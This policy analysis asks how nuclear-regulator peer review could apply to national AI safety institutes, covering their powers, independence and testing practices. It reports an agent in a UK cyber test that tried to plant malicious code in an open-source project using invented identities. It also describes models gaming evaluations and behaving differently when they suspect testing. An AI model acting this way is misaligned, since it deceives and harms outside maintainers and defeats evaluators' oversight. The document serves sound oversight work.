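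A case that became public three weeks before the 2026 mission shows a different limit of the reviews. Chubu Electric applied in 2015 for approval of two reactors at its Hamaoka plant under the post-Fukushima rules. In February 2025 an informant contacted the NRA, which began questioning the company in May. In December the company admitted that its own investigation had confirmed misconduct in its calculations of the earthquakes the plant must withstand. The NRA found that the company had deliberately manipulated data and stopped reviewing the application.

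The NRA's own experts had been examining the application for about ten years. A visiting team that studies procedures and samples a few cases would be very unlikely to catch such a fraud, but it can check that informants have a safe way to come forward. The 2007 team did this, and commended a legal reporting scheme that had produced 36 reports from company staff, some of which revealed falsified data. AI institutes also rely partly on what companies tell them, so reviewers of their test methods would need to ask what happens when a developer's employee reports a problem.

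### Does the self-assessment do the work?

Defenders of the service can reply that critics focus too much on the visit, when much of the benefit comes from the self-assessment, as it seems to have done in Britain. But the self-assessment takes a lot of resources. At the IAEA's workshop on the lessons of the missions, Jammal said that it should take fewer, even though the IAEA had already cut the number of questions by 75%.

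The recent Japanese missions partly support the defenders. In 2016, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) had already identified several of the team's main concerns and begun to deal with many of them. Before the 2026 mission, it listed the graded approach to licensing as a problem in the self-assessment material it sent to the IAEA in November 2025. The commissioners discussed reforms twice before the team arrived. The NRA concluded in an evaluation of its own preparations that the internal meetings and study sessions had kept staff aware of the importance of nuclear and radiation safety.

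It is still hard to give the self-assessment all the credit. The NRA had also made the graded approach part of its medium-term goals for the period starting in April 2025, so it might have reformed its licensing without any mission. Even if hosts find most of their problems themselves, a visit from 18 foreign experts is probably useful because it gives the host a deadline and makes it harder to write a flattering account.

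NISA also wrote a self-assessment for the first Japanese mission, and five IAEA and foreign experts came to Tokyo four months early to check that it was consistent and complete. Neither NISA nor its visitors concluded that NISA was insufficiently independent, although it was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power. Self-assessment seems to help an organisation that already wants to find its faults, but someone else has to be willing to raise questions that are awkward for the host's government.

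## What powers and tasks do the AI institutes have now?

Of the Network's ten members, only the European Union's AI Office can force a company to open an AI model to testers or take it off the market. South Korea also has an AI law with penalties, but it gives the powers to a minister rather than to the country's AI Safety Institute. The other members can test only what developers agree to show them. The British and American institutes have no legal power over developers, but they have well-documented access to unreleased models.

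### The ten members

The table shows the position in late 2026 for Britain, the United States and the EU. For the other seven, it shows what their founding decisions and laws set out, and governments may have changed some details since. "Voluntary" means that a body has no legal right to see an unreleased model and would need the developer's agreement, which not every body has.

| Member and body | Parent | Legal basis | Main tasks | Unreleased models | Power over developers |
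|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Government decision, 2025 | Monitoring, testing, advice to regulators | Voluntary | None |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry | Government decision, 2024 | Safety research and funding | Voluntary | None |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision, 2024, and AI Act | Supervision of general-purpose models | Legal powers apply mainly after release | Information requests, market restrictions, fines |
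| France: INESIA | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | Government decision, 2025 | Coordination of evaluation and security research | Voluntary | None |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Government decision, 2024 | Testing guides, coordination of ministries | Voluntary | None |
| Kenya: no institute when it joined | Digital economy ministry | None | Representation in the Network | Voluntary | None |
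| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University, with state funding | Government designation, 2024 | Research on testing and safe design | Voluntary | None |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | State research institute ETRI, under the science ministry | AI Basic Act | Testing, research on methods, support for companies | Voluntary | None of its own |
| UK: AI Security Institute | Science department until a 2026 reorganisation | Ministerial decision | Testing, research on safeguards and control | Voluntary, from at least three developers | None |
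| US: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Standards agency NIST, in the Commerce Department | Decision of the Commerce Secretary | Testing, voluntary standards, study of foreign AI | Voluntary, under signed agreements | None |

Apart from the AI Office and the Korean institute, these bodies rest on government decisions that ministers can change without a vote in parliament, as happened with the British and American institutes. The IAEA's standards require a government to establish its nuclear regulator through the legal system, so an IRRS team would probably see the lack of legislation as a gap. This is less obviously a fault in a research body, and it let governments start quickly.

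France's INESIA is an arrangement between four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. Reviewers would have to examine all four, which should be manageable, since the 2019 mission to Britain covered 16 regulatory bodies.

Canada's institute funds academics through the research organisation CIFAR and works on the government's own priorities through the National Research Council. Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to a university research centre. One of the centre's funders regulates telecommunications and media, but the centre has none of that regulator's powers.

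Australia joined the Network through its industry department and announced an institute only in November 2025. The institute was to test and monitor AI and advise existing regulators, which would keep their powers. Kenya joined without an institute, so reviewers may find little testing there to examine. Its officials could still help review other countries, as the Irish and Australian reviewers did in Britain.

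### Britain's change of name

Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, and that other programmes in the department would handle bias (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). He presented this as a clarification, saying the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

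That is only partly right, because the institute's founding paper had listed societal impacts, including biased outputs, among the subjects it would evaluate. The change removed some of the institute's work but left most of it in place. Kyle kept the tests for help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. He also said that risks might come from the models themselves, not only from people misusing them.

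The AI Security Institute's website lists research areas including alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee systems that may not behave as intended) and autonomy (whether models can copy themselves or evade human control). The institute also studies how AI could influence people's views, so it did not give up all research on society.

Kyle added a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and promised closer work with the defence science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. This probably makes a foreign review harder, because more of the institute's work now involves secrets. Kyle said Britain would share the research with its allies, but a government may share a result with an ally and still keep the methods from a review team drawn from ten members.

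The institute's place in government has also become less clear. In mid-2026 its website listed it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the government has since reorganised its departments. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release issued jointly by the Cabinet Office and the institute in October, suggests a closer tie to the centre of government but does not make clear who runs the institute.

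UK ministers have repeatedly described the AI Security Institute as a source of evidence. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Lloyd answered for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In April 2026 the AI minister repeated this view in a written answer and said that the institute's role was to build evidence for government decisions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

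The institute still has good access to models. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the minister told Parliament in July that the institute received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The institute can also test models under conditions unavailable to ordinary customers. In late July it ran 122 cyber tests with AI agents that had internet access, and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

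Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute identified no real-world harm. The tests showed that the institute can find serious problems, but also that its testing can endanger outsiders. If the institute finds a problem before a model's release, it can warn the developer and ministers, but it cannot require a fix or delay the release.

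The access also depends on companies continuing to cooperate. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) regard this way of working as under threat. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a power to stop a developer.

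In July the AI minister declined to rule out a law. In December, less than three weeks after the committee's report, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that most advanced AI comes from the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it legislated alone.

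The argument has some force for a country with a medium-sized market that makes few of the leading models. But the EU has taken the same risk with a larger market, and if developers keep releasing their best models there, Reynolds' case will look weaker. Companies might also show less to an institute that could later punish them, which Reynolds may have had in mind. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

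### The American centre and its third name

The United States has changed its institute more than Britain has changed its own. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his preferred term for AI.

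The current task list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, carries over the tasks of June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems, and it has six tasks:

- It develops guidelines for measuring and improving security, and helps industry write voluntary standards.
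- It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, especially cyber, biological and chemical risks.
- It compares the abilities of American and adversary systems and follows the adoption of foreign ones.
- It looks for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
- It coordinates evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.
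- It represents American interests abroad, guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and works for American dominance of international standards.

The first two tasks would suit a peer review well, but the last would make one awkward, because an American reviewer at the EU AI Office would come from an organisation with orders to resist some of what the host might do. Nuclear regulators' staff do not normally join an IRRS team under such orders.

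The centre's other statements have a similar emphasis. In March, NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for the centre, three of which concerned adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the centre seeks practices in the Network that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. These aims don't rule out careful testing, and the centre did contribute to the shared best practices. But an agency whose mission is to advance its country's industry could have reasons to keep an unflattering review of its work private.

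The centre looks stronger as a testing body. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure a model's knowledge as well as whether it refuses to answer. The agreements allow tests in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part.

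The centre also builds tests with companies. Under an agreement from February 2025, it worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject, and that Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. Models generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. They usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use.

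Scale builds testing tools for private customers as well as governments. A review of the American centre would therefore have to look at who writes its tests and whether they also work for the companies whose models it tests.

#### The classified half

In June 2026 President Trump issued an order that split the testing of advanced models between agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several departments to create a secret process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to selected partners. The order does not name the centre and gives its parent agency, NIST, only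 a consulting role.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit for AI models. Congress could still require one, but the administration has chosen not to.

Because of this split, a foreign peer review team might examine the centre's unclassified work thoroughly and still learn nothing about the NSA's benchmark, which could matter more to the government's decisions. Any peer review report would need to state this limit prominently.

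The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's double role, in which the same official sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Using them for classified tests seems more practical than a visit from nine other governments, although assessors who depend on the defence department for contracts may hesitate to embarrass it.

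The White House finalised the framework for the voluntary scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

#### Who directs the centre, and what it publishes

The centre has had no permanent head for months. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned a few months later. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) also reports, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry. Others expect the connection to bring the centre more influence and money.

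The same story says that the centre has stopped publishing its research. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) had released a letter about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings from tests of advanced models. The story's claim is too broad, at least by December, because NIST's list of the centre's publications includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out in August, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. The centre has also issued a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps a person with a task, and is taking comments on it until February 2027.

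The centre rarely publishes its findings on American companies' models. The 2026 assessments that the list identifies by model cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all from Chinese companies. Outsiders can therefore check some of the centre's methods but few of the results that American developers might dislike. A peer review could help if the reviewers saw the unpublished results and could say publicly whether the work was sound.

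Congress may establish the centre in law. In June, a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do so and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that members postponed deciding how much money the centre needs. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or rename, but would not by itself give it power over developers.

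### The EU AI Office as a regulator

The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves most AI systems to national authorities but gives the European Commission sole power over general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and many other products. The Commission exercises this power through its AI Office. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had legal duties such as keeping technical documentation. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

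The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can start by demanding documents from a provider. If these do not show whether the provider is complying, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a serious risk, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code. The Commission can then require the provider to fix a breach, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market.

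A provider that breaks the rules or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Office's work is much closer to that of a nuclear regulator. It assesses models, can demand evidence, helps to enforce the law and writes guidance, so it has some counterpart to four of the five core processes that an IRRS mission examines. It has no counterpart to the fifth, authorisation, because a company does not need its permission to release a model. The Commission can force a model off the market, but only after someone has found a reason to do so.

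The AI Office's power is also weakest before a model goes on the market, when the British and American institutes do some of their most useful work. The Act generally does not cover research, testing and development at that stage. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, which may be before training ends, but notification does not give testers access to the model. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The British institute may therefore see a model before the AI Office does, even though it would have to persuade the company to cooperate and the AI Office can compel it.

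Reviewers would have to ask the AI Office whether it treats companies equally, whether it has a consistent policy on fines, and whether a provider can challenge the evidence from an evaluation. Nuclear experience is directly useful for these questions, which don't apply to the other members.

### South Korea and Japan

Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. The Act lists the institute's tasks, which include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with other countries. The institute also supports the Act's safety rules for very large models, which require companies to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the minister.

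The institute can therefore influence how companies meet a legal duty, but the minister enforces it. The minister can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to correct them. A company that ignores an order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). That is trivial for a leading AI developer, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Still, a Korean developer has more reason to listen to the institute than a developer would have in a country with no such law.

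Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not give its institute a comparable role. Under the Act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the state can investigate harmful cases and offer guidance, but the Act contains no penalties and does not name the institute. Japan's institute publishes guides to evaluation and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also brings together ministries and public research bodies. The government adopted a national AI plan under the Act in December 2025 and intends to strengthen the institute, but it can change a plan more easily than a statute.

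The agency that houses the Japanese institute answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which housed NISA while also promoting nuclear power. This conflict of interest is less dangerous for an institute that grants no licences, but it could still affect which models the institute tests and what it publishes. Similar conflicts exist elsewhere. The British statement on the renaming begins with a plan to build one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation, and the AI Office is also meant to encourage European AI.

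### Regulators, testers, standards bodies and coordinators

The EU AI Office is the only one of the ten that is clearly a regulator, though it also tests models. Britain's institute is the clearest example of a testing body. The South Korean and Singaporean institutes are also testing bodies, as is Australia's if it has developed as planned. South Korea's is the closest of these to a regulator because its methods support a law that the minister can enforce.

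The American centre is both a testing body and a standards body. NIST has long written technical standards that companies adopt voluntarily, and the centre adds evaluations of particular models. Japan's institute combines standards work with coordination by writing guides and bringing ministries together. France's INESIA is mainly a coordinating office, although some of its member organisations run tests. Canada's institute is harder to classify because it mostly funds and directs research, but it is closer to the coordinators than to Britain's large in-house testing team. Kenya's ministry is also a coordinator, and it had no institute when it joined.

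The British, American, South Korean and Singaporean bodies could review each other's testing with little argument over whether they do the same job. The EU AI Office could join them for reviews of its evaluations, but no other member has the experience to judge how it uses fines and market restrictions. To have its enforcement reviewed, the Office would have to look outside the institutes, perhaps to the South Korean ministry that enforces the AI Basic Act or to regulators in other industries.

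## What could institutes without licensing powers review in each other?

AI institutes could review most of each other's work even though few of them have any legal powers. All of the ten core IRRS modules except authorisation, inspection and enforcement have some counterpart at a testing institute. The questions nuclear reviewers ask about money, staff and independence would need little change. The questions about testing would be mostly new, but the Network has already written some of the material for them.

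### The nuclear modules applied to an institute

The entries in this table are judgements based on the institutes' published tasks. The EU AI Office has its own column because it is the only member that can compel developers.

| IRRS module | Counterpart at a testing institute | Counterpart at the EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Government responsibilities | Founding decision, aims and budget | AI Act, Commission decision and budget |
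| 2. International arrangements | Work in the Network | Work in the Network |
| 3. Organisation and staffing | Independence, staff and skills | Independence, staff and skills |
| 4. Management system | Procedures for planning, checking and approving tests | The same, plus procedures for legal cases |
| 5. Authorisation | None | None, since a model needs no permission |
| 6. Review and assessment | Evaluations of models | Evaluations, plus checks of providers' documents |
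| 7. Inspection | None, since developers choose what to show | Partial: powers to demand documents and access |
| 8. Enforcement | None | Market restrictions, withdrawals and fines |
| 9. Regulations and guides | Voluntary guides to testing | Guidance on legal duties |
| 10. Emergency preparedness | Warnings to ministers and developers | The same, plus providers' incident reports |

The nuclear modules fit AI safety institutes less closely than a count of modules suggests. Review and assessment is one of ten modules for a nuclear regulator, but it is most of the job for Britain's institute. A nuclear regulator mainly checks evidence that a company submits, as Japan's regulator did with the earthquake calculations for Hamaoka. Because a testing institute produces the evidence itself, its reviewers have to judge whether it runs good experiments. The nuclear questions about assessment would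 suit the AI Office better, because developers must give it documents to check.

The modules on government and organisation carry over more easily. Reviewers could ask whether the founding decision gives the institute a clear task, whether its budget covers that task, and how it would cope if its best engineers left for a developer. In the United States, they would also have to ask how the centre's work relates to the NSA's secret benchmark. The emergency module could also apply, even though an institute sends nobody to the scene of an accident. An institute may be the first to learn that a new model can do something dangerous, so reviewers could check whether staff know whom to call and how quickly.

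South Korea and Kenya need different treatment from the other members. An IRRS mission reviews a country's whole system, so a mission to South Korea could include the science ministry, which can investigate and fine companies. For Kenya, which joined without an institute, a better model is the optional module for countries starting a nuclear programme. According to the IAEA's *IRRS scope*, the host chooses which phases of development the team should examine, and the team also reviews the earlier ones. Reviewers could examine what Kenya's ministry would need before it tested anything.

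### Would it still be a regulator review?

A nuclear regulator could fairly object that a review that leaves out licensing, inspection and enforcement is not a review of a regulator. The IAEA's rules support this objection, because a mission must cover modules 1 to 10 to be called an IRRS mission. *Peer Review Service*, an older IAEA summary of the IRRS, also lists an established or developing regulatory body as a prerequisite.

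The IAEA said in a 2011 information sheet that the service's modules let it tailor a mission to the host's needs, so supporters of an AI version could answer that the service is flexible. But even on a limited-scope mission, the team examines all the core processes for the facilities covered.

The American experience shows how firm this rule is. *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation* (Gavrilas, 2024) sets out the options for a new mission to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The 2010 mission to the NRC left out research reactors, radioactive waste and much else, but still reviewed all five core processes for power reactors. For the new mission, NRC staff considered covering only new technologies such as small reactors and advanced fuels. The IAEA replied that it could not support this, because it designs missions around types of facility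 and activity, and its standards are not limited to new technologies.

NRC staff also proposed to leave X-rays and radon in mines out of the review, because the NRC has no jurisdiction over them. This is a little closer to the AI case, since it means a host need not be reviewed on powers it lacks. The comparison is limited, though, because most AI institutes have no power over anything, while the NRC lacked it only for certain sources of radiation.

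The mission to the IAEA itself, in autumn 2024, looks like a stronger precedent. The agency uses radiation in its laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco, and a regulator on its own staff oversees their safety. Ten regulators from ten countries and two IAEA staff members reviewed this arrangement over ten days. It was the first IRRS mission to an international organisation. World Nuclear News reported that the team leader, Carl-Magnus Larsson, called it "a replicable model for other organisations".

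However, the internal regulator has the powers that most AI institutes lack. According to the IAEA, the visitors watched it inspect a laboratory for insect pest control. They told it to finish its procedures for authorisation and to draw up an inspection plan that matches the risks. The mission shows that the service can work for a very small regulator outside any national government, but not that it can work for a body that doesn't regulate anyone.

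The 2024 mission is more useful as a lesson about independence. The internal regulator works for the organisation it oversees, much as an AI institute may work for a ministry that promotes AI. The team advised the IAEA to "consider formalising" arrangements that would keep the regulator independent. This was worded as a suggestion, and the team that visited Tokyo in 2007 also made only a suggestion about independence. The IAEA runs the review service, selects the reviewers and had two of its own staff on the team, so the team was not very independent of the organisation it was reviewing. Ten institutes that meet several times a year and review each other would have a similar problem.

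The objection to the name is sound, because a peer review of AI institutes would cover testing bodies, and calling it a regulator review would mislead the public about the host institute's powers. Governments rely on an institute's tests whatever its powers, so the review would still be worth having.

Dropping the nuclear label would also avoid a dispute with governments. A team that applied the IAEA's requirements literally would have to report the lack of licensing as a serious gap in nearly every country. Governments such as the British and American ones have chosen not to make testing compulsory, and they would be unlikely to invite foreign reviewers to call that choice a failure. The team would also have no basis for the finding under the IRRS citation rule, because no agreed standard for AI requires a licence. It could still report the practical effects of lacking the power: how often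 developers refused access, how late they granted it, and which tests the institute had to drop.

### Reviewing the tests

#### Choice and validity

A review of testing would start with the institute's choice of tests. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they run anything. They should then explain how each test relates to that ability, look at some of the questions by hand, and consider whether the model may have seen the answers in training. They should also check that the test isn't "saturated", meaning that the strongest models all score too highly for it to separate them.

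Reviewers could ask for a dated statement of purpose, the list of tests that staff considered and rejected, and human experts' scores on the same questions. Without a human comparison, a reader can't tell whether a score of 10% is good or bad.

Reviewers should also check whether the institute's tests support its conclusions. For example, the American centre's DualChem questions measure what a model knows about chemistry. A high score is a reason for concern, but it does not by itself show that the model could guide a beginner through making a weapon. The Network warns of a related problem with automatic scoring, which may lead evaluators to measure what a machine can mark instead of what they care about.

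#### Elicitation

Elicitation is the most important subject for a review, because readers cannot detect a weak effort from the published score. Under the Network's guidance, evaluators record every change they make to their prompts and settings, with its reason and effect. The settings include how much reasoning the model does before answering, how many attempts it gets, and whether its safeguards are on. The company that hosts the model can also matter, because the same model may have different abilities on different hosts.

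A team could read these records to see how long the staff kept trying and why they stopped. As a more direct test, two visiting evaluators could spend a few days trying to improve the host's score on a model that is already public. If they raised it a lot, they would learn more than they could from interviews. This would need computing time and some preparation, but no developer's permission.

The Network advises evaluators to catch technical faults by checking that their early results are broadly in line with the developer's own scores and investigating any large difference. This is sensible, since a faulty setup often lowers a model's score. But an institute that looks for faults only when its result differs from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. Reviewers should ask whether staff also look for faults when the scores match.

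#### Logs and quality checks

Outsiders need adequate logs to check a test. The members recommend keeping everything the model received and produced, along with the model version, the exact version of the test code and all settings. Each log should have a label showing whether it comes from a trial run or the final one. A reviewer could pick a published figure at random and ask staff to reproduce it from the logs. If staff can't, the institute has a problem even if the figure is correct.

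Reviewers can also use the logs to check whether anyone examined how a model got its score. Models sometimes cheat by searching for the answers online, deleting the parts of a test they fail or finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment. Some also write that they are probably being tested, and may behave differently as a result. The Network therefore recommends that evaluators read transcripts, especially those of failed or strange runs, and use automated scanners when there are too many to read.

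Another language model often marks the answers. When it does, evaluators should compare its marks with human ones on a representative sample. A review team could ask for this comparison and mark a few answers itself.

#### Statistical reporting

An institute can report the same results in ways that give very different impressions. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in a set on any one attempt. Its average score is 20%. If evaluators give it ten attempts and count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, its expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, provided the attempts are independent. This second measure, called pass@k for k attempts, might suit a study of attackers who can keep trying, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how reliable the model is.

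Reviewers should therefore ask why the institute chose its measure and whether it did so before seeing the results. They should also check the margins of error. In AI 800-3, a document on statistical methods, NIST tested generalised linear mixed models on results from 22 advanced AI models and three well-known tests. These statistical models are more elaborate than current methods. They can account for differences in difficulty between questions, and in many cases they estimated the uncertainty more precisely. An institute need not use them, but its staff should be able to explain the assumptions behind their own method. A visiting statistician with the raw results for each question could recalculate the main figures in an afternoon.

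### Reviewing the institute around its tests

#### Security and dangerous material

An institute with early access to a model may hold information that criminals, foreign states and the developer's competitors want. It may also keep questions and answers about biological or chemical weapons. Reviewers could ask who can use the unreleased model, how the institute records that use, where it keeps dangerous answers and when it deletes them. They could check most of this without seeing any of the material. UK AISI reported in July that the Canadian institute also treats knowledge of how to get round a model's safeguards as something to withhold. A review report would have to leave out such details too.

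Institutes could also review each other's containment measures. After the unauthorised actions in Britain's July cyber tests, a review team could ask who approved the agents' internet access, who was watching and how quickly they could stop a run.

The 2024 mission to the IAEA suggested that the agency consider rating events at its laboratories on the international scale for nuclear incidents and reporting those at level 2 or above to its member states. AI safety institutes could similarly agree to tell each other about testing accidents above a certain severity. That would probably prevent more harm than a review every few years, because another institute's test environment may have the same fault.

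#### Independence from developers and ministers

An institute can lose its independence to a developer that supplies its models or a minister who funds it. For private evaluators embedded in AI companies, the AI Evaluator Forum wants to ban ownership by those companies and other significant business with them. It also wants evaluators to be free to publish their disagreements with each other or with company staff. Government institutes usually meet the ownership condition easily, but some work closely with developers or with firms that serve them.

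The most useful evidence would be the institute's agreements with developers. These should show whether a company can delay a report, edit it or end access after a bad result. Reviewers could also compare the testers' first draft with the published version and ask who requested each important change. Some changes will be harmless, such as removing a trade secret. If a warning became weaker after a minister's office saw it, the reviewers should ask why. They should also count the evaluations the institute completed but never published, which is particularly important for the American centre.

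Hosts would be most reluctant to show their files on this subject, and it is where the 2007 review of NISA failed. Reviewers might learn more from interviewing junior testers away from their managers than from reading the institute's formal policy.

#### From a finding to a decision

Finally, reviewers could examine what happens to an institute's findings. In a nuclear review, the modules on licensing and enforcement help to show whether the regulator acts on what it finds. An institute without licensing powers has to persuade someone else to act, so reviewers should trace what happened to a few past findings after they left the institute. They could establish when testers first saw a problem, when the developer and the minister heard about it, and what each of them did.

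France's INESIA has published advice that evaluators with limited resources should first decide which decision their work will inform, who will make it and what result would change the next step. A review team could put the same questions to the institute and then to the officials who received its reports. If a minister remembers "the model is safe" when the testers reported only that they had found no serious danger, the institute has not explained its findings well enough. The minister may be at fault, but the institute could still make the first page of its reports clearer.

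### What standard would the host have to meet?

An IRRS team compares its host with requirements that IAEA members have agreed. The institutes have nothing as firm, but they have a start. After the San Diego meeting of December 2025, the Network agreed on eight principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, sets them out:

- Evaluators should state the purpose of an evaluation before they develop or run it.
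- They should be open about methods, so that others can, in principle, repeat the work.
- They should choose settings that fit the purpose, such as a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of their work even when resources are short.
- They should report each evaluation separately and explain the elicitation behind it.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
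- They should take steps to make results robust and applicable outside the test, and state the uncertainty.
- They should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work less well in some of them.

These principles are sensible but too general to settle many arguments, since almost any institute could claim to check the quality of its work. The principle about purpose is more useful because reviewers can check whether a dated document exists.

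The July guidance is much more specific. The Network wrote its 20 pages for third-party evaluators, especially new ones with limited resources. The guidance doesn't name the institutes as its audience, but they also evaluate other people's models, and it draws on their experience. Members would find it awkward to argue that they need not follow the advice they give to private firms.

A bigger problem is how much the guidance leaves out. It covers automated tests of what models can do, using tests that already exist. The members excluded:

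- tests of safeguards, including red teaming;
- tests of agents;
- assessments that need specialist judgement;
- tests of propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do;
- uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves a person's performance over a baseline such as internet search;
- open-world evaluations, a newer field;
- advice on building new tests and on interpreting results.

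This list includes much of the institutes' most important work. Britain's institute tests cyber agents and studies safeguards, and the American centre builds its own tests and is drafting a guide to measuring uplift. A team that kept strictly to the July guidance could give an institute an excellent report without looking at the tests its government cares about most.

The members can fill some gaps with existing documents. For agents, the guidance points to several, including a protocol from the independent evaluator METR and NIST's AI 800-2, on which the Network based much of its text. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes AI 800-2 as a set of voluntary practices for evaluating language models and agent systems. It also has a section on analysing and reporting results, a subject the Network's guidance mostly leaves aside.

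But NIST released AI 800-2 only as a draft, in January 2026, and the Network was still citing the draft in July. NIST asked the public which practices in the draft were established and which were only emerging, and a review team would need to know this before criticising anyone for not following them. The American centre wrote the document alone, and part of its job is to secure American dominance of international standards. Other members may prefer a text they have agreed together, even if most of the wording is the same.

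More general standards would help less. NIST has proposed a first draft of an international standard on AI testing, but intends it as a broad framework that does not prescribe methods. In August 2026 it published another draft framework, which helps organisations design their own assessments and also covers agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Such tailored assessments may suit a hospital or a bank, but a peer review needs some practices that every institute shares.

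Even a complete guide to testing would not cover how an institute is run. The Network's guidance contains nothing about staffing, conflicts of interest, the secure storage of unreleased models or a minister's right to see a draft. The IAEA's requirements for independence and management, without the parts about nuclear licences, would be a better starting point for these subjects.

The Network is probably the right body to write the missing rules. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares groups that could set AI standards. A group of the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration, most of which now belong to the Network, scores high on expertise and speed but low on legitimacy, because it excludes most of the world. Fort considers it suitable for setting standards on both testing and how organisations manage their work. The main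 international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, include many more countries but work slowly and usually revise a standard every five years. Low legitimacy matters less for peer review within the group, since members would judge only each other.

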